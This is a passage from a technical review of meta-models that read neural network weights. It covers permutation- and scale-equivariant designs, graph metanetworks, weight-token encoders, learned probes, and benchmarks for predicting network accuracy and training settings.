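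Because of the dense parts, the number of coefficients grows with (L + n₀ + n_L)², where L is the number of weight matrices, n₀ the number of inputs and n_L the number of outputs. For the digit classifier this is 797², or about 635,000, per pair of channels, up to a constant factor. The Neural Functional Networks (NFNs) of Zhou and colleagues come in two versions. One is equivalent to DWS. The other uses the smaller layer that treats all neurons as reorderable, and adds position codes to the input and output weights so that the meta-model can still distinguish between pixels. This layer's size grows only with L².

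Many tests of these designs use implicit neural representations (INRs), small networks that each store a single image by mapping a pixel's coordinates to its colour. The meta-model must identify what the image shows using only the weights. On INRs of CIFAR-10 photographs, the smaller NFN reached 46.6% accuracy with only 35% as many parameters as the larger one, which reached 44.1%. The larger version was better at predicting the accuracy of small CNNs, which have few inputs and outputs, so the dense blocks add few parameters.

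Both designs depend heavily on the architecture of the subject networks. Navon and colleagues acknowledge that their layers fit one specific MLP architecture and are complicated to implement. They also report that DWS was difficult to train on some tasks, probably because they lacked a good way to initialize it. NFNs also handle simple CNNs by treating the positions within a filter as extra channels. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) extends the approach to more general collections of weight arrays, again using position codes to break symmetries that the subject network does not have.

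### Attention between weights

Zhou and several of the same coauthors replaced the averages with attention in *Neural Functional Transformers* (2023). Averages give every weight in a row the same influence, whereas attention lets the influence depend on the values.

Plain attention between all the weights would be equivariant to neuron permutations, but also to reorderings that change the subject network's function, such as moving a weight into a different layer. A Neural Functional Transformer (NFT) therefore also compares the rows of one matrix with the columns of the matrix before it. In the two-neuron network, this means multiplying (2, −4) by (3, −2) entry by entry and adding the results. The sum is 14 if both lists order the neurons the same way and −16 if only one is swapped, so the comparison detects whether the neurons are correctly paired. Learned codes for each layer let the NFT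 tell the layers apart. The paper proves that the combined layer is equivariant to neuron permutations and to no other reordering of the weights.

NFTs improved accuracy on INR classification by up to 17 percentage points over earlier methods. But the computation needed to compare rows and columns grows with the cube of the layer width, so NFTs are best suited to narrow subject networks for which the linear designs are too simple.

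### Networks as graphs

*Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (Lim, Maron and colleagues, 2023) represents the subject network as a graph, with each neuron as a node and each weight as an edge, and then applies a graph neural network. Kofinas and colleagues published a related design in 2024. Graph neural networks were designed for data such as molecules, where the numbering of the nodes is arbitrary, so they are already equivariant to reordering the neurons. Each hidden neuron is a single node attached to both its incoming and outgoing weights, so the same permutation applies to both sets of weights.

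Each node i has a feature vector vᵢ, and each edge from j to i has a feature vector eᵢⱼ, which initially contains the weight. In a basic version, one layer of the meta-model updates them in two steps, where F, G and H are small MLPs:

vᵢ ← G(vᵢ, Σⱼ F(vᵢ, vⱼ, eᵢⱼ))

eᵢⱼ ← H(vᵢ, vⱼ, eᵢⱼ)

In message passing, F computes a message for every edge at a node, and the node adds up its messages, so their order does not matter. After several layers, the meta-model averages the edge features to predict a property of the whole network, or uses each edge's final features to output a new value for the corresponding weight.

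A convolutional filter with four weights may help compute 1,024 values when it slides over a 32 by 32 image. To keep the graph small, Lim and colleagues make one node per channel and one edge per filter weight, instead of a separate edge for every use of the weight. They represent a layer's biases as edges from an extra node, and a residual connection (which adds a layer's input to its output) as edges with a fixed weight of 1.

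A meta-model that takes networks as graphs can process many architectures. Lim and colleagues trained one on a mixture of CNNs, ResNets, vision transformers and networks that treat an image as a set of pixels, with 970 to 87,658 parameters. DWS and NFNs could not take this mixture as input. The graph design is also easier to implement, and on small MLPs it performed about as well as designs made specifically for MLPs.

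Memory is the main limitation of the graph-based approach, since every weight needs its own feature vector. For the 21-million-parameter ViTs of Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, the graph has 46,951 nodes and 19.8 million edges, and a meta-model with more than one message-passing layer did not fit on a 64 GB GPU. With a single layer, information travels only between adjacent neurons, whereas the most distant nodes are 27 steps apart.

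Kalogeropoulos and colleagues reduce computation by running one layer on the full graph and then merging nodes. Merging the neurons of each attention head or layer leaves 208 nodes and 363 edges, and merging the heads leaves 88 nodes and 123 edges. Running many more layers on graphs this small takes almost no extra computation. For tasks that need an output for every weight, the meta-model copies the merged features back to the full graph and combines them with the original ones. In one test, it adjusted the remaining weights of pruned ResNets in a single pass. When 20% of the weights remained, ordinary fine-tuning took about 200 steps to match it.

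In one version, the researchers replaced the full-size message-passing layer with one adapted from Hartford and colleagues, which updates each weight from the means of its row, column and matrix. This version used about 60% less GPU memory, ran up to 2.2 times as fast, and predicted accuracy as well or nearly as well. The new layer apparently doesn't connect a neuron's incoming weights with its outgoing ones, which suggests that estimating accuracy in these zoos requires little information about which of these weights belong to the same neuron.

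### What the designs can express

Restricting a model to equivariant layers might prevent it from computing something useful. Dayan and colleagues examined this for meta-models that take MLPs as input and proved that DWS, both versions of NFNs, and the graph designs of Lim and Kofinas are equally expressive, meaning they can all approximate the same maps. The NFT differs from them on some inputs, but it is equally expressive when no two neurons in the same hidden layer have equal biases.

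Their main results concern universality, the ability to approximate every continuous map of a given kind as closely as desired on a bounded set of weights. They distinguish four settings, according to whether the target depends only on the subject network's function and whether the output is a vector or another network:

| Target depends on | Output is a vector | Output is a network |
|---|---|---|
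| Only the function | Universal (example: test accuracy) | Universal if biases are distinct and the architecture is large enough (example: editing an INR's image) |
| The particular weights | Universal if biases are distinct (example: curvature of the loss) | Universal if biases are distinct (example: choosing weights to prune) |

The unconditional result in the table covers all the designs except the NFT, which also needs distinct biases. The proof relies on these meta-models being able to simulate the subject network on any chosen input. If no meta-model of this kind can distinguish two sets of weights, the two networks must give the same output on every input.

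Equal biases cause trouble when the target depends on the weights themselves. Consider two networks, each with two hidden layers of four neurons. All biases are 0, and all weights outside the middle matrix are 1. The middle matrices are:

| Network | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| B | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

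Every row and column contains two ones, so all the neurons in a layer receive the same messages in both A and B. Message passing therefore cannot distinguish the networks. But reordering the neurons cannot turn A into B, because A's matrix has rank 3 (three linearly independent rows) and B's has rank 2. The networks compute the same function, as the first result requires. Dayan and colleagues use a pair like this in their proof.

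Distinct biases remove the problem because a meta-model can use them to put the neurons in a standard order. In the two-neuron example, the biases are −1 and 5. Sorting by bias puts the neuron with −1 first whatever the original order, leaving an ordinary task on a fixed list. Exact ties are unlikely after normal training but more common when the weights are heavily quantized. A network whose biases all start at zero has ties until training separates them. The theory also holds under several alternatives to the requirement that biases be distinct.

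### Producing a network as output

The condition on size is needed because these meta-models output weights for the same architecture as the input, and some operations, such as taking the absolute value, can make a function more complicated. The two-neuron network has bends at x = 1/3 and x = 2.5, where its neurons switch on or off, and its output crosses zero at x = 1.5. Taking the absolute value adds a third bend at the crossing. Two hidden ReLU neurons can produce at most two bends, so no choice of weights for this architecture can represent the absolute value.

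Dayan and colleagues get around this by having the meta-model output several networks and averaging their predictions. They tested the method on a standard task, editing an INR so that the handwritten digit it stores becomes thicker. With eight output networks, the mean squared error of DWS fell from 0.0229 to 0.0136, and that of the graph design of Lim and colleagues fell from 0.0196 to 0.0106, which is 34% below the previous best of 0.0160. The meta-model did not need more parameters, but the edited result is eight networks, equivalent to one with hidden layers eight times as wide. Greater capacity may not explain the whole gain, because averaging may also cancel some of the individual networks' errors.

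The theorems show what a meta-model could represent with suitable parameters and enough capacity, but they do not guarantee that training will find those parameters or that the trained meta-model will work on new networks. Published scores also vary considerably for the same design. On the digit-thickening task, Lim and colleagues reported an error of 0.0603 for their graph design, about three times the 0.0196 that Dayan and colleagues list for it before ensembling. In their comparison, the single-output versions of DWS and the graph design differ by only 0.0033. Implementation and training can therefore matter more than the choice between equally expressive designs, and practical considerations such as memory and the variety of architectures are better reasons to prefer one.

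### Adding scaling symmetry

None of these designs takes account of positive scaling in ReLU networks. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis added it to the graph approach in *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024), which introduced ScaleGMN. A scale-equivariant function f satisfies f(qx) = q·f(x) for every positive q, so multiplying its input by ten multiplies its output by ten. Linear maps have this property, but a meta-model made only of linear maps would be too limited. ScaleGMN multiplies a linear map by a function that ignores scale:

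f(x) = Γx · g(x/‖x‖)

Here Γ is a learned matrix and g can be any small network. Dividing x by its length removes the scale from the input to g, while Γx preserves that scale.

Messages are harder to handle because each weight connects two neurons with separate scaling factors. If neuron j is scaled by qⱼ and neuron i by qᵢ, the weight from j to i is multiplied by qᵢ/qⱼ. As *Symmetry-Aware Fully-Amortized Optimization with Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2025) explains, the message to a neuron should scale with the receiving neuron's factor. The sender's features scale with qⱼ, so multiplying them by the weight gives a message that scales with (qᵢ/qⱼ)·qⱼ = qᵢ. In the running example, scaling the first neuron by 10 leaves the product of its incoming and outgoing weights at 6. For tanh networks, the corresponding symmetry is a change of sign, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

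Building scaling symmetry into a meta-model makes sense when the answer depends only on the function each network computes and the networks in the collection differ in scale. In the digit-thickening comparison of Dayan and colleagues, a version of ScaleGMN had an error of 0.0189, only slightly below the 0.0196 of the ordinary graph design. However, a fully scale-invariant meta-model cannot use the norms of the weights.

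### Attention heads

Transformers require further changes. The heads of an attention block can be reordered, as can the dimensions within each head, provided that the query and key matrices change together. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues point out that earlier graph designs treated these matrices as ordinary linear layers and so captured the symmetries imperfectly. Their graph has separate nodes for each head. A single edge holds both the query weight and the key weight for a given input and dimension, so the two are always reordered together. Merging the nodes of a head then removes the order of its dimensions but leaves the heads interchangeable.

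This covers only reorderings, but attention also allows the more general invertible changes to the query and key matrices described earlier. The meta-model in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* respects this larger symmetry for its two-block transformers. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues found this meta-model intractable on their 21-million-parameter ViTs, so for now the permutation-only graph is more practical for large transformers.

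### Random reordering and alignment

A simpler option, called permutation augmentation, is to use an ordinary network as the meta-model and randomly reorder the neurons in each training example. This works with any meta-model architecture and any known permutation symmetry, but training can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible orderings.

Another approach is to align the networks first. An algorithm such as Git Re-Basin reorders the neurons of each network so that its weights match those of a reference network as closely as possible. An ordinary meta-model can then treat each position in the list of weights as having roughly the same meaning in every network.

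Navon and colleagues compared both options with DWS. Two tasks were to recognize the digit or item of clothing stored in an INR, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. In a third, the meta-model adjusted image classifiers so that they worked better on corrupted photographs:

| Meta-model | Digits recognized | Clothing recognized | Adjusted classifiers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MLP | 17.6% | 19.9% | 64.3% |
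| MLP with random reordering | 29.3% | 22.8% | 64.7% |
| MLP after alignment | 59.0% | 47.8% | 67.7% |
| DWS | 85.7% | 67.1% | 71.4% |

Without adjustment, the classifiers were 60.9% accurate. Alignment closed more than half the gap between the ordinary MLP and DWS on both recognition tasks, while random reordering helped much less. Zhou and colleagues got similar results for random reordering, which raised an MLP's accuracy on digit INRs from 14.5% to 21.0%, while an NFN reached 92.9%. The MLPs fit even their training data poorly.

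Networks that store the same image differ in more than the order of their neurons. When Navon and colleagues trained DWS on ten INRs of each clothing image, each with a different seed, its accuracy rose from 67.1% to 75.1%. A perfectly equivariant meta-model would gain nothing from reordered copies of one network, so the improvement must come from other variation between training runs. Han and colleagues describe a method that creates more variation by aligning two networks and averaging their weights to make a new training example.

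Finding the best alignment is computationally hard. Practical algorithms only approximate it, and the work grows with the size and number of the networks. An equivariant meta-model avoids this step, so it is better suited to collections of independently trained networks, particularly when there are too few examples to learn the symmetry from data. Alignment is still attractive for a modest collection that shares one architecture, because any existing model can then take the aligned weights as input.

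Fine-tunes of a single base model usually need no alignment, since they start with their neurons in the same order. An ordinary meta-model can therefore identify a neuron by its position, while a permutation-invariant one has to identify it from its weights.

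## Encoding larger networks with statistics, weight tokens and probes

Memory limits the size of the networks that most equivariant meta-models can take as input, and some work with only one architecture. For larger or more varied networks, researchers use less demanding encoders that summarize each layer with a few statistics, cut the weights into chunks for a transformer, or run the subject network on chosen inputs. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber, 2024) calls an encoder "mechanistic" if it takes the weights as input and "functionalist" if it only runs the network. Han and colleagues call these "model-based" and "model-free".

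### Layer statistics

Unterthiner and colleagues summarize the weights and the biases of each layer separately, using seven numbers for each: the mean, variance, minimum, maximum, median, and 25th and 75th percentiles. Their CNNs have four layers, so 4,970 parameters become 4 × 2 × 7 = 56 numbers. An ordinary method such as a set of decision trees makes the prediction from these numbers.

Reordering the neurons only moves entries around within a matrix or bias vector. The values themselves stay the same, and so do their mean, variance and percentiles. However, many other rearrangements also preserve the statistics while changing the function. Take two networks with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons, zero biases and outgoing weights of 1 and −1. They differ only in their first weight matrix:

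| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights of neuron 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Incoming weights of neuron 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Mean, variance | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 |
| Five percentiles | 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1 |
| Output | ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) | ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁) = 0 |

Both matrices contain two zeros and two ones, so all seven statistics are the same, but network B outputs zero for every input. Layer statistics summarize the values in a layer but don't capture which neurons those values connect.

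How well layer statistics work depends on the task. Kahana and colleagues found that the statistics gave 39.8% accuracy at recognizing the handwritten digit stored in an INR, against 92.3% for a graph-based encoder. For predicting the accuracy of small CNNs, the statistics were nearly as good as the graph-based encoder.

Unterthiner and colleagues found that the 56 statistics predicted accuracy better than the full list of weights, even though the statistics are computed from those weights. They suggest that their predictors could not learn to sort the weights, which computing percentiles requires, and that a shorter input needs fewer training examples. Their predictor for full weight lists depended little on how the weights were arranged. Shuffling the weights within each of the three convolutional layers changed its accuracy estimates by less than 5 percentage points on average, although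 such a shuffle would normally ruin the classifier. An accuracy predictor can therefore do well without capturing how a network works.

### Weight tokens

A transformer can process a network's weights as a sequence of tokens, much as it processes text. In 2021, Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth introduced an encoder of this kind in *Hyper-Representations*. It turns the weights of each neuron or convolutional filter into one token, because giving every weight its own token took too much memory for all but the smallest networks. It then adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position. A transformer processes these tokens together with an extra one, which gathers information from the others. A linear map compresses the extra token into a short vector z, the network's code. A second transformer, the decoder, is trained to rebuild all the original weights from z.

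Training requires no labels, which makes it self-supervised. It minimizes a weighted sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss is the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt weights. For the contrastive loss, the researchers make two altered copies of each network by reordering its neurons and sometimes setting a stretch of its weights to zero. The encoder should give the two copies similar codes. For copies i and j of the same network, the loss is

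−log [exp(s(zᵢ, zⱼ)/T) / Σₖ exp(s(zᵢ, zₖ)/T)]

where s measures the similarity of two codes (after a small extra network has transformed them), k runs over every other copy in the batch, and T is a constant. The loss is small when copy i is much more similar to copy j than to copies of other networks.

On networks with 100 parameters, training with the reconstruction loss alone rebuilt the weights well (R² = 0.96), but a linear model could predict the networks' accuracy from the codes with an R² of only 0.69. Adding the contrastive loss lowered the R² for reconstruction to 0.84 and raised the R² for predicting accuracy to 0.90. Reordering the neurons during training was essential. Without reordering or any other alteration to the networks, the combined version reached a reconstruction R² of only 0.49 on new networks.

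The codes outperformed layer statistics on most tasks, but the researchers used linear models for both. This comparison probably understates how much information the statistics contain, because Unterthiner and colleagues raised the R² of accuracy prediction from 0.73 to 0.98 by replacing a linear model of the same statistics with decision trees.

The method also required a lot of compute for the size of the subject networks. These had between 100 and 4,970 parameters, while the largest encoder and decoder had 65 million. Because the encoder took in all the weights at once, it could not handle much larger networks, and it worked with only one architecture.

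SANE, the encoder from the earlier discussion of model zoos, removes both restrictions. Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning*, first standardize the weights of each layer and align every network to a reference with Git Re-Basin. They then cut each neuron's incoming weights into tokens of a fixed length, 288 for ResNets, and fill any remaining space with zeros. In the earlier example of a digit classifier, each of the 64 neurons in the first layer has 784 incoming weights. These would take three tokens, the last padded with 80 zeros, so the weight matrix would become 192 tokens. Each token has three position labels, which give its place in the whole network, its layer, and its place within that layer.

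A ResNet-18 has about 50,000 tokens, too many to train on at once. SANE therefore trains on windows, which are randomly chosen runs of 256 consecutive tokens, using the same two kinds of loss. Training memory depends on the size of the window, not the size of the network. To encode a whole network, SANE processes it in overlapping pieces and averages the codes of all its tokens into one vector of 128 numbers.

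SANE was trained on ResNet-18s with about 12 million parameters, over a thousand times more than the networks in the 2021 experiments. It also encoded networks as large as ResNet-101, which has about 45 million. Falk and colleagues later trained a version of SANE on public models averaging roughly 80 million parameters.

Larger inputs have not made the codes clearly better than simple statistics for predicting a network's properties. On ResNet-18s, SANE predicted accuracy about as well as layer statistics. On small CNNs trained on STL-10, a set of photographs, its R² was 0.31, compared with 0.92 for the statistics. Averaging the token codes loses some information, and the windows may add little. Windows of 32 to 2,048 tokens gave similar training losses, so Schürholt and colleagues suggest that either 2,048 tokens are still too few or context matters less than they had assumed. But SANE can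 also generate networks, which statistics cannot. The best ResNet-18s from its decoder classified about 68% of CIFAR-10 images correctly before any further training.

### What pre-training adds

Self-supervised training could also prepare a meta-model for a task with few labels. In the Cambridge master's dissertation *Pre-training Meta-models for Interpretability*, Dordevic (2023) cut networks into chunks of eight weights, hid each chunk with a probability of 20%, and trained a transformer to fill in the missing values. This adapts a common way of pre-training language models, in which the model predicts hidden words. Dordevic then trained the whole meta-model on labelled networks and compared it with one that started from random weights.

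One collection contained CNNs trained with different settings. In another, each CNN had learned only nine of the ten MNIST digits, and the meta-model had to identify the missing one. The CNNs' nine outputs either kept their numerical order or were in random order:

| Prediction | 500 labelled networks: from scratch | 500 labelled networks: pre-trained | Full set: from scratch | Full set: pre-trained |
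|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization gap (R²) | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Activation function | 73.0% | 78.1% | 82.8% | 83.7% |
| Initialization method | 65.6% | 62.9% | 63.2% | 72.2% |
| Missing digit, outputs in order | 63.5% | 45.8% | 93.8% | 84.5% |
| Missing digit, outputs shuffled | 20.8% | 30.2% | 37.8% | 40.0% |

The full sets had 6,500 labelled examples for the first three tasks and 5,000 for the missing digit. Pre-training helped most with the generalization gap when labels were scarce. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, because the 500 test examples for the first three tasks are checkpoints from only about 100 training runs.

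Pre-training made the easier version of the missing-digit task harder to learn. In that version the outputs are in order, so the meta-model can probably read the answer from the last layer. Dordevic suspects that pre-training made it rely less on this shortcut. The accuracy of filling in weights also poorly predicted how useful pre-training was. The reconstruction R² was 0.53 on the missing-digit collection but only 0.13 on the other collection, where pre-training helped more consistently.

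Ordinary supervised training can be enough when there are plenty of labels. Dordevic trained a similar transformer on each task without pre-training, using about 30,000 MNIST networks. It identified the optimizer used to train each network 99.7% of the time, compared with 66.4% for a linear model using the fixed codes of *Hyper-Representations*.

### Learned probes

Probing avoids the weights altogether. If f is the subject network and p₁ to pₖ are the probes, the meta-model predicts

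y = C(f(p₁), f(p₂), …, f(pₖ))

where C is a small classifier. Reordering the hidden neurons leaves f unchanged, so the responses stay the same, and so does the prediction. This also holds for positive scaling and for any other change to the weights that preserves the function. The inputs and outputs have a fixed order.

In the statistics example, the probe (3, 1) distinguishes the two networks because it gives 2 in network A and 0 in network B. But the probe (2, 2) gives 0 in both, so the choice of probes matters. Probes are usually learned together with the classifier, by sending gradients back through the subject networks while keeping their weights fixed.

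Kahana and colleagues tested this on INRs, where a probe is a pixel position and the response is the colour there. With 128 learned probes, the meta-model recognized 95.5% of handwritten digits and 80.8% of clothing items, compared with 92.3% and 72.7% for the graph encoder without probes. But when they replaced the learned probes with random positions, accuracy on clothing rose to 85.6%, apparently because the learned probes had overfitted to the training networks.

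Deep Linear Probe Generators (ProbeGen) gives each probe a short learned code zᵢ and uses one shared generator to turn the codes into probes, pᵢ = G(zᵢ). The generator consists of several linear layers with no nonlinear functions, such as ReLU, between them. A chain of linear maps is itself a linear map, so the extra layers do not make the generator more expressive. But they change which solution training finds, and the paper cites evidence that they favour simpler ones. For image classifiers, the layers are convolutional, which gives nearby pixels in a probe related values. Adding nonlinear functions or removing the convolutions made the results worse.

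With 128 probes, ProbeGen recognized 98.4% of digits and 87.7% of clothing items. It did much better than ordinary learned probes, but on clothing it beat probes at random positions by only about two percentage points.

The responses also suggest that ProbeGen's accuracy predictions may depend largely on how confident a network is, and little on what it has learned about particular objects. More accurate classifiers gave more confident answers to ProbeGen's artificial images. A predictor that used only the entropy of each response, a measure of how evenly a classifier spreads its probabilities, ranked the networks with a Kendall's τ of 0.88, against 0.93 for the full method.

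### Probing recurrent networks

Herrmann and colleagues compared six encoders on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state from each step to the next. Each encoder used layer statistics, a flat list of weights, one token per neuron, an adapted DWS design, fixed probes or interactive probes. With interactive probes, each input depends on the subject network's earlier responses.

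In theory, interactive probing can require far fewer inputs than a fixed set. For example, eight networks could each correspond to one endpoint of a branching path, with three left-or-right forks on the way to each endpoint. Each possible input corresponds to one fork, and a network outputs 1 if its route turns right there and 0 otherwise. An interactive method can identify a network with three inputs by following its route. A fixed set has to cover all seven forks, because for every fork there are two networks whose outputs differ only there. With 1,024 networks, the interactive method needs 10 inputs and the fixed set needs 1,023. For some other sets of functions, interaction brings no advantage.

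The researchers trained 1,000 small recurrent networks on each of two kinds of task. In the first, each network learned to generate strings from one of 216 artificial languages, each of which fixes how many times the letters a, b, c and d appear relative to one another. In one language, for example, every string has one more b, one fewer c and two more d's than it has a's, as in "aabbbcdddd". In the second, each network classified handwritten digits all rotated by the same angle, which differed from network to network.

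They pre-trained the encoders by emulation. An encoder compresses a subject network into 16 numbers, and a second recurrent network, the emulator, uses those numbers to imitate the subject network's outputs. On the languages, the emulation loss was 0.015 with interactive probes, 0.023 with fixed probes and at least 0.043 with the encoders that used weights. The emulator generated the languages well only when the 16 numbers came from interactive probes. On the rotated digits, both probing methods had a loss of 0.017, compared with 0.024 for the best other encoder.

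This comparison somewhat favours probing, because emulation rewards information about behaviour. Probing also did better at identifying the language or rotation, but DWS was the most consistent at predicting accuracy, the generalization gap and the training step. Pre-training mattered most for interactive probing. Without it, interactive probes did worse than fixed ones at identifying the rotation, perhaps because the labels alone gave too little feedback for them to learn a good sequence of inputs.

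### Cost, transfer and access

| | Layer statistics | Weight tokens | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for each new network | A few calculations per layer | A transformer pass over all the tokens | One run of the network per probe |
| Work to train the meta-model | Very little | Training a large transformer | Running the subject networks and computing gradients through them |
| Architectures it can mix | Those with the same number of layers, unless it uses only some layers | Any that it can cut into tokens of the same size | Any with the same inputs and outputs |
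| Access to a new network | Weights | Weights | Ability to run it |

Probing small networks takes little computation. In tests by Kahana and colleagues, ProbeGen with 128 probes needed 3.4 billion arithmetic operations to process a batch of CNNs, while the graph encoder needed 94.6 billion. Training a probing encoder is harder for large networks, because every step requires gradients through several subject networks. Kahana and colleagues say this takes computing resources comparable to training such a network, and they leave large image generators to future work. Weight tokens avoid this computation because the subject network never runs.

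A meta-model can accept a new architecture without making good predictions about it. Unterthiner and colleagues trained a predictor on last-layer statistics from small CNNs, which are 14 numbers for any architecture, but it ranked ResNets with only moderate accuracy. After training on ResNet-18s, SANE encoded larger ResNets and other CNNs, and a measure taken from the codes correlated with the networks' accuracy. However, the larger networks were generally more accurate, and their additional layers raised the measure, so the correlation may partly reflect size.

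Probing works on networks available only through an online service, because the trained meta-model needs only their responses. But each output must mean the same thing in every network in a collection. If one classifier's third output means "cat" and another's means "truck", ordinary probing cannot compare them directly. Probing also cannot produce a result for each layer or weight, which rules out tasks such as pruning or editing a network.

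Herrmann and colleagues point out that a probing encoder that uses only a network's outputs cannot distinguish two networks that compute the same function with different algorithms. This is the most important limitation for automated interpretation, and adding more probes would not help. An encoder that uses the weights could distinguish the two networks if it preserves the connections between neurons, which layer statistics discard.

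## Predicting accuracy and training settings from weights

Meta-models most often predict test accuracy, and researchers commonly use this task to compare encoders. Meta-models also predict the generalization gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy) and facts about the training run, such as the learning rate, the optimizer, the initialization method, or the epoch at which a checkpoint was saved.

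For a target with a few possible values, such as the optimizer, the usual score is the share of correct answers. For numerical targets, researchers use R² and Kendall's τ, which can disagree sharply. Here are two predictors on the same five networks:

| Network | True accuracy | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% | 20% |
| 2 | 60% | 58% | 30% |
| 3 | 70% | 75% | 40% |
| 4 | 80% | 72% | 50% |
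| 5 | 90% | 88% | 60% |

R² compares a predictor's squared errors with those of always guessing the average. The true accuracies average 70%, and their squared distances from 70 add up to 1,000. Predictor A's squared errors add up to 25 + 4 + 25 + 64 + 4 = 122, so its R² is 1 − 122/1,000 = 0.88. Predictor B is 30 points too low every time, so its squared errors add up to 4,500 and its R² is 1 − 4,500/1,000 = −3.5.

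Kendall's τ depends only on how a predictor orders the networks. Five networks form ten pairs, and predictor A orders nine of them correctly and one incorrectly (networks 3 and 4), so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Predictor B orders all ten correctly, so its τ is 1, and it would correctly pick the best network even though it would be useless for estimating accuracy.

### Accuracy from simple statistics

Unterthiner and colleagues trained their small CNNs on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), and greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). Each network has three convolutional layers of 16 filters and a dense final layer. For each dataset, they trained accuracy predictors on 15,000 networks and tested them on the remaining 15,000 or so. They compared a linear model with a sigmoid output, a fully connected network, and boosted decision trees (a sequence of small trees,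 each correcting the errors of the earlier ones). They tried 1,000 configurations for every combination of predictor, input and dataset.

The trees were the best predictor overall. Their R² depended on the input as follows:

| Input | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 layer statistics | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| All 4,970 weights | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
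| The 170 weights of the last layer | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.969 | 0.967 |
| Seven statistics of the whole network | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.914 | 0.908 |
| Training settings, without weights | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.935 |
| Learning rate only | 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.034 |

The last layer alone was almost as informative as the full list of weights. On CIFAR-10, where the networks' accuracies have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, an R² of 0.984 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.5 points.

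### Training settings from a slice of the weights

Eilertsen and colleagues predicted how a network had been trained from its weights. Their first meta-classifiers took as input all 92,868 weights of a CNN, and all the CNNs had the same architecture. A deep meta-classifier, which slides filters along the flattened list of weights, identified five of six settings fairly accurately and had trouble only with batch size. A linear classifier that used 480 layer statistics was nearly as accurate on the optimizer and the activation function.

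A second group of meta-classifiers received only 5,000 consecutive weights from a random position, about 5% of an average network. The networks also varied in depth and width. The deep meta-classifiers still did well, and initialization was the easiest setting to recognize. As the slices grew from 100 to 20,000 weights, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of their length. Longer slices improved predictions of the activation function most, which suggests that its traces are spread more widely through the network.

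Some settings left traces far from the layers they directly affect. For example, the fully connected layers partly revealed the size of the convolutional filters. The linear classifier identified the optimizer mainly from biases in the convolutional layers. But in a preliminary experiment with less varied networks, removing the biases and normalization parameters made no significant difference to the deep meta-classifiers, so the other weights must carry much of the same information. Traces of the initialization faded fastest in the first and last layers during training but never disappeared.

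Eilertsen and colleagues removed networks below an accuracy threshold for each dataset, such as 25% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on MNIST, so these results do not come from recognizing failed runs. However, removing failures can create correlations between settings that were chosen independently. For example, constant initialization rarely works with a sigmoid activation function, so a surviving network with constant initialization is less likely to use sigmoid. A meta-classifier could gain a little accuracy by using one setting as a clue to another.

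### Later encoders on shared benchmarks

The most common benchmark for accuracy prediction is the greyscale CIFAR-10 part of the Small CNN Zoo. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, collected published scores for it and added their own Universal Weight Encoder, which groups the weight dimensions that must be reordered together and applies attention to summaries of the groups:

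| Encoder | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| ScaleGMN | 0.941 |
| Graph transformer of Kofinas and colleagues | 0.935 |
| NFN, only hidden neurons reorderable | 0.934 |
| Universal Weight Encoder | 0.933 |
| Graph network of Kofinas and colleagues | 0.931 |
| NFN, all neurons reorderable | 0.922 |

The best and worst results differ by only 0.019, so this benchmark no longer distinguishes well between designs. *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks* (Kofinas et al., 2024) reports that even layer statistics are only slightly behind the graph encoders on it. The same paper introduced a collection of CNNs with varying architectures, on which layer statistics did much worse than the graph encoders.

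Larger networks also reveal bigger differences. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues compared several encoders on their own zoos and on small transformers trained on MNIST. The hierarchical graph in the table is their two-level version with the cheaper first layer, and a dash means that there is no score:

| Encoder (Kendall's τ) | ResNet-18, 10% of training set | ResNet-18, full training set | Small transformers | ViTs with 21 million parameters | ViTs of unseen architectures |
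|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 0.677 | 0.837 | 0.879 | 0.877 | 0.795 |
| SANE | 0.584 | 0.633 | – | – | – |
| Ordinary graph | 0.744 | 0.900 | 0.916 | 0.804 | 0.577 |
| Hierarchical graph | 0.837 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.940 | 0.863 |

Merging nodes made no difference on ResNets with the full training set but helped considerably when there were few examples. The ordinary graph did worse than layer statistics on both sets of larger ViTs. On the 21-million-parameter ViTs, memory limited it to a single message-passing layer. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues attribute SANE's low scores mainly to a training set about a fifth the size of the one in the original SANE study.

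On the unseen architectures, layer statistics had a τ of 0.795 but an R² of only 0.554, while the hierarchical graph had an R² of 0.962. The statistics were therefore more useful for ranking these networks than for estimating their accuracy. They did better at predicting error on corrupted images, where they had the highest τ of any method (0.847) with 10% of the ResNet training set.

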